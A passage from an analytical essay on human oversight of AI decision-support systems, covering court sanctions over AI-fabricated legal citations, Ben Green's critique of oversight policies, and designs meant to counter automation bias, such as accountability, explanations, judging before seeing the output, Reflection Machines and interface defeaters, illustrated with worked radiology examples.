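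In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court jointly considered two cases in which lawyers had cited fictitious authorities. In one, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client. The court held that lawyers must check the accuracy of research done with AI, whether they did it themselves or relied on someone else's. It referred lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to proceedings for contempt of court.

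Judges have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft court orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had already withdrawn the orders. The main fault in these cases, as in *Ayinde*, was a failure to check.

Invented citations are also unusually easy to check. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and if it doesn't exist, the system's past accuracy can't justify citing it. By contrast, a system's label on a lung nodule may be right even when the visible evidence points the other way. The sanctions therefore support a duty to check what is easy to check and to take a contrary result seriously, but they don't show how a court would treat a radiologist who deferred to a system with a better record than her own.

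### Green's criticism and a reply

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that the policies make matters worse by giving false assurance about flawed systems, helping to legitimise their use, and letting agencies and software companies shift responsibility to the staff who operate them. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

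The bail study supports Green's view that people cannot correct automated systems, but that view is too strong as a general claim, because the child-welfare call workers and a minority of the bail judges did correct theirs. Green's criticism is more convincing when applied to the rules, which seldom require anyone to check whether the operators in a particular office or hospital can correct the system. Article 14 requires that people be able to override an output, but someone with that power may still be unable to tell when to use it.

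Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the proposal. Under a similar rule, a hospital couldn't defend a mediocre system by pointing out that a radiologist signs every report.

A defender of the duty to judge can accept all of this and reply that the duty still determines who must explain a decision. Without it, a patient who asks why he was sent home may hear from the doctor that the software decided, from the developer that the software only advises, and from the hospital that the doctor signed. SCHUFA gave a similar answer when it told the refused borrower that its customers made the decisions. If the radiologist has a duty to judge, at least one person owes the patient an explanation and can't refer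 him to someone else.

This reply works only if the person who must answer had the time, information and authority to decide differently. If the hospital allows thirty seconds per scan, the duty gives the patient someone to hold responsible but mainly protects the hospital, as Green fears. The law can, however, hold more than one party responsible. The SCHUFA ruling made the credit agency answer for the score even though someone at the bank took the final decision. Similarly, the law could hold a hospital responsible for adopting the system and for the pace of work, and the radiologist for what she did about the spikes.

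## Designs meant to keep operators judging

Giving a radiologist a duty to judge doesn't help her notice a wrong label, or make her take the evidence seriously once she has noticed it. Researchers have therefore tried changing the conditions in which operators decide, for example by telling them they will have to justify their accuracy, or by having a second program question them. Jovchevski and colleagues favour what they call "epistemic friction", design features that make operators stop and think before they act on a cue.

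A design that makes operators look at the evidence may not help those who look at it and then defer to the system anyway. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, notes that over-reliance may also come from a desire to avoid responsibility. Lowering an operator's trust in the system wouldn't help much when that is the cause.

A design can be worthwhile because it improves decisions, or because it lets the operator tell the patient why the evidence did or didn't change what she did. Most designs that do one probably help with the other, but some don't.

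### Accountability for accuracy

Jovchevski and colleagues report that accountability reduced errors in the flight-simulation experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, but only among participants who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. It did not reduce errors among those who were accountable only for tracking, a separate part of the task. People seem to direct their effort at what they have to answer for. A hospital that reviews its radiologists only on how many scans they read per hour may make them feel very accountable without making them check anything.

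Later studies partly support this. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but holding them accountable removed this difference.

Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability on experienced pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, since careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Imposing accountability may have had no significant effect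 because telling a conscientious pilot that she is accountable gives her no new reason to be careful.

How long the effect lasts is also unclear. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found few studies of accountability in work with automation, and none settled this question. In his own experiment, 40 people played a game with an automated partner, and half expected an interview afterwards. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

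Sharing the work can weaken accountability. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who did so with a partner. Those who had a partner and did not expect to be assessed individually cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the partners did no better than one person working alone. The problem did not appear among partners who expected individual feedback. Under rules that require two people to confirm a result, such as the EU's rule on biometric identification, each person may likewise leave the checking to the other.

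Accountability mainly discourages operators from failing to look at the evidence, since an operator who defers can cite the system's record. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, found that requiring people to explain how they reached a judgment changed their confidence without making them more accurate. Accountability can even do harm, since Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that it made people more likely to let irrelevant information dilute their judgments. A radiologist who expects questions might therefore give weight to details of the patient's history that have nothing to do with cancer.

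### Explaining the output

One design shows operators why a system produced a label, to help them spot mistakes. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a game and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not make people less likely to follow wrong advice, and sometimes made them more likely to. But people decided faster with explanations, and often more accurately.

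These results are compatible. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user follows 60 of the correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 72 questions right. With explanations, she follows 72 of the correct answers and 11 of the wrong ones, so she gets 81 right. The explanations increase her automation bias but improve her decisions overall. Counting only the wrong answers she followed would make the explanations look harmful.

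An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it makes checking easier. In five maze experiments with 731 participants, people's over-reliance on an AI depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the amount of money at stake. Some explanations may fail because checking them takes nearly as much work as solving the problem. Suppose the lung software highlights the nodule in red. The radiologist learns where the software found something, but not whether it interpreted the edges correctly. If it instead displays "benign because the edges are smooth", she can see that the edges are spiky and the explanation is false.

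A false explanation of that kind could help even a radiologist who is inclined to defer, because it gives her a reason to doubt the system itself. A plausible explanation may have the opposite effect, as when Dzindolet's participants trusted an aid more after learning why it made mistakes. It can also make a radiologist sound as if she has judged the case when she has only repeated the software's explanation to her patient, without checking it against the scan or knowing whether the reasons it gives are good.

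### Judging before seeing the cue

A hospital can hide the automated system's label until the radiologist has recorded her own assessment. This makes it harder for her to sign off without looking at the image, and it prevents the label from influencing what she sees there.

It also makes the radiologist's agreement with the system more informative. In the earlier worked example, the system is right 95% of the time and she is right 85% of the time. If they judge independently and reach the same answer, that answer is right about 99% of the time. If she copies the system's label, the answer they agree on is right only 95% of the time, the same as the system alone.

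In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that forced people to think before they accepted an AI's advice, including one in which they had to decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked the most effective ones least. Doctors who find such a feature irritating may persuade their hospital to switch it off.

Having operators judge a case before they see the system's advice does less to stop them from deferring to it afterwards. In the dermatology study, physicians answered before they saw the language model's advice, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so answering first may still have kept some physicians from switching.

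Recording a judgment first should not bind the operator to it. The radiologist in the worked example is usually wrong when she disagrees with the system, so she would make many mistakes if she became attached to her first answer. The main benefit for an operator who defers is having to notice that she is changing her mind. The form could then include a question about what changed it, so that she has to address the evidence she recorded.

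### Reflection Machines

A Reflection Machine is a second program that questions the operator about a decision instead of recommending one. In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) describe how one might work in a clinic for chronic back pain. It would receive the patient's data and the decision-support system's recommendation, and perhaps information about the doctor, such as how long she took to decide. It would then base its questions on the weakest evidence for her decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and any test she hasn't done that could have changed the recommendation.

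Their example is a 40-year-old man who has had back pain for over a year. The pain spreads to his legs when he walks, eases when he rests and is worse downhill. The clinic's existing tool gives him a 28% chance of benefiting from surgery, so the surgeon sends him to a combined physical and psychological programme, where his pain persists. A physiotherapist there suspects spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after surgery he has no symptoms. Haselager and colleagues think a Reflection Machine could have done what the physiotherapist did, but earlier.

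The case shows how a question could help, but not how often. One patient who benefits doesn't refute a 28% chance of benefit, and a machine that raised the possibility of stenosis with every similar patient would also lead to unnecessary scans. The paper's back-pain machine is still hypothetical, although Haselager and colleagues mention a technical prototype by Cornelissen and others.

The closest controlled test of such designs is *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared how people used an AI's suggestions before and after they received extra support. When the support was questions from the AI, people became significantly better at following its correct suggestions and rejecting its incorrect ones. Written explanations brought a small improvement that was not statistically significant. Practice alone doesn't easily explain the difference, since both kinds of support came at the same stage.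 But according to the study, questions can also cause overthinking and lead people to rely too little on good advice.

The questions that Haselager and colleagues propose seem better suited to an operator who hasn't considered the evidence than to one who defers to the system. If a machine asks the radiologist for the strongest evidence of cancer, she can immediately cite the nodule's spiky edges and the patient's smoking. She had already considered both, and she still trusts the system's judgment over her own. It would be more useful to ask her how many spiky nodules the developer tested the system on, or whether the system received the patient's smoking history. If she can't answer, she learns that she doesn't know whether to trust the system's label.

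A doctor might also defer to a Reflection Machine, which generates questions for her. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that this risk is smaller because the machine doesn't state facts, and because developers have become better at keeping language models within set limits. This is only partly convincing, since a question can suggest an answer. A doctor who thinks highly of computers may take "Have you considered stenosis?" as a diagnosis.

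The designers also have to decide when the system should show doctors a question. If it does so only when there is strong contrary evidence, doctors will learn to treat a question as a sign of a problem and the absence of one as a sign that the decision is safe. They could then make errors of omission whenever the system fails to show a question. Showing questions for every case avoids this, but doctors will spend a lot of time on questions about decisions that were fine. Showing them for a random sample of ordinary cases as well as the suspicious ones might be a reasonable compromise.

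Doctors might also answer the questions by rote. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this could happen, as it does with checklists, and suggest questions that vary, depend on the details of the case and respond to what the operator wrote. Such questions should be harder to answer with "spikes noted" every time. But they acknowledge that users and language models may adapt to each other over months of use, so a test that lasts an afternoon can't show whether the questions still work after a year. Two of the studies they cite in support of reflective tools concern a general test of reflective thinking and the academic work of university students, whose conditions differ from those of tired professionals who use the same tool every day.

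Jovchevski and colleagues do not propose Reflection Machines for decisions that people must make within seconds, but they point out that military teams can do some of the moral thinking before an operation. A Patriot crew with a minute to respond can't discuss whether to believe the computer. But its commanders could have asked a week earlier what the crew should do if a friendly aircraft failed to answer the electronic identification query, and then changed the rules of engagement.

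### Defeaters in the interface

Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed in 2025 that designers build defeaters, or reasons to doubt an output, into the interfaces of decision-support systems. As in the debate about epistemic authority, defeaters can be rebutting or undercutting. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a system that diagnoses Condition A from a scan. A rebutting defeater might show laboratory values from the patient's record that fit Condition B better. An undercutting defeater would instead give reasons to doubt the quality of the data or the way the system processed them.

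For the lung nodule, a rebutting defeater could be "Spiculated edges and heavy smoking are both associated with cancer." An undercutting defeater could be "The software did not receive this patient's smoking history" or "The validation study included only 12 spiculated nodules."

Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters more appropriate against automation bias. This seems right for an operator who hasn't looked at the evidence, but wrong for one who defers to the system. The radiologist already has the rebutting evidence and has set it aside because she trusts the system. A reason to trust it less for this patient might change her mind, and only the undercutting message provides one.

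If the system has already taken the laboratory values into account, a doctor who treats them as a rebutting defeater can count the same evidence twice. The interface should therefore show whether the system used the evidence it displays. If the system didn't use it, that is an undercutting defeater.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite no controlled test of defeaters with operators, but related designs give some indication of what to expect. In a 2023 study, Cabitza and colleagues gave physicians evidence for and against a decision, much as a rebutting defeater would. The physicians liked being encouraged to reflect, but their decisions were no more accurate. The reliability cues that raised physicians' scores in the 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1 are more like undercutting defeaters, although the two studies are too different to compare directly.

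Too many warnings would overload operators, who may start to dismiss them all. Suppose that a program labels 1,000 nodules benign and is wrong about 50. If the interface shows a warning on 400 of them, including 45 of the wrong ones, about eight in nine warnings are false alarms, and a busy radiologist will soon stop reading the warnings. If it shows only 50 warnings, of which 30 are justified, she has good reason to take each one seriously. But 20 wrong labels now have no warning, and she may trust those more than she would if the program never gave warnings. Jovchevski and colleagues leave the right balance to further research in each field.

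### The cost of rejecting good advice

Friction can also make people reject correct advice. Yao, in a student thesis on AI and misinformation, cites 2024 research suggesting that measures to help people reject false content may also make them less willing to accept accurate content. Overall accuracy can hide this effect because it combines the mistakes a design prevents with those it causes.

Let *e* be the share of a system's "benign" labels that are wrong. Suppose a design reduces the share of wrong labels that the radiologist accepts by *a*, and increases the share of correct labels that she rejects by *b*. She makes fewer mistakes overall only if

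e × a > (1 − e) × b.

If 5% of a system's labels are wrong, a design that cuts an operator's acceptance of wrong labels from 80% to 40% reduces her total mistakes only if it leads her to reject at most about an additional 2% of the correct labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the limit is about 17%. A design that reduces mistakes when the system is inaccurate can therefore increase them when it is more accurate.

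The calculation changes if one mistake is much worse than the other. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless follow-up, the limit for the more accurate system rises from about 2% to 21%. Friction is easiest to justify where it pushes people towards the cautious option. A hospital might reasonably have a program prompt clinicians to reconsider every discharge of a patient with a suspicious history, but not every follow-up scan.

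### Better decisions with worse reasons

Suppose, using invented figures, that three hospitals use the program that labels 1,000 nodules benign and gets 50 of them wrong. The first hospital uses the program alone. The second adds a Reflection Machine, and its radiologists have to explain every discharge. The third shows an amber light on the 50 labels that seem least reliable based on its records, and 30 of those labels are wrong. Its radiologists order a follow-up whenever the light is on and otherwise accept the label.

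| Hospital's design | Missed cancers | Needless follow-ups | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added design | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Reflection Machine | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Amber light | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The Reflection Machine halves the number of missed cancers but increases the total number of mistakes. It is still better than nothing if a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless follow-up. The amber light is better than either because it prevents as many missed cancers as the Reflection Machine's questions do and causes no extra follow-ups.

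The radiologist at the hospital with the light makes better decisions for her patients as a group by thinking less about each of them. But a patient who asks why he was sent home will get a better answer at the hospital with the Reflection Machine, because the radiologist there has thought about the spikes and can explain why she discounted them, even if she is wrong. The radiologist with the light may be able to say only that it was off.

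Most patients would probably choose the light, and it is hard to see why a hospital should accept more mistakes so that its radiologists can give better explanations. The hospital could also improve the explanations easily by telling radiologists what the light means. It stays off only when the system has a good record on nodules with the same features, and radiologists who know this, and know what the record is, can give the patient an answer about his own scan. The hospital needs enough past cases to know where the system fails, however, so a hospital with a new system may have to rely on questions for a while.

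A court shouldn't use the same arrangement to decide guilt, even if a light beside the case file would lead to fewer wrongful convictions, because a defendant is entitled to have the judge consider his evidence.
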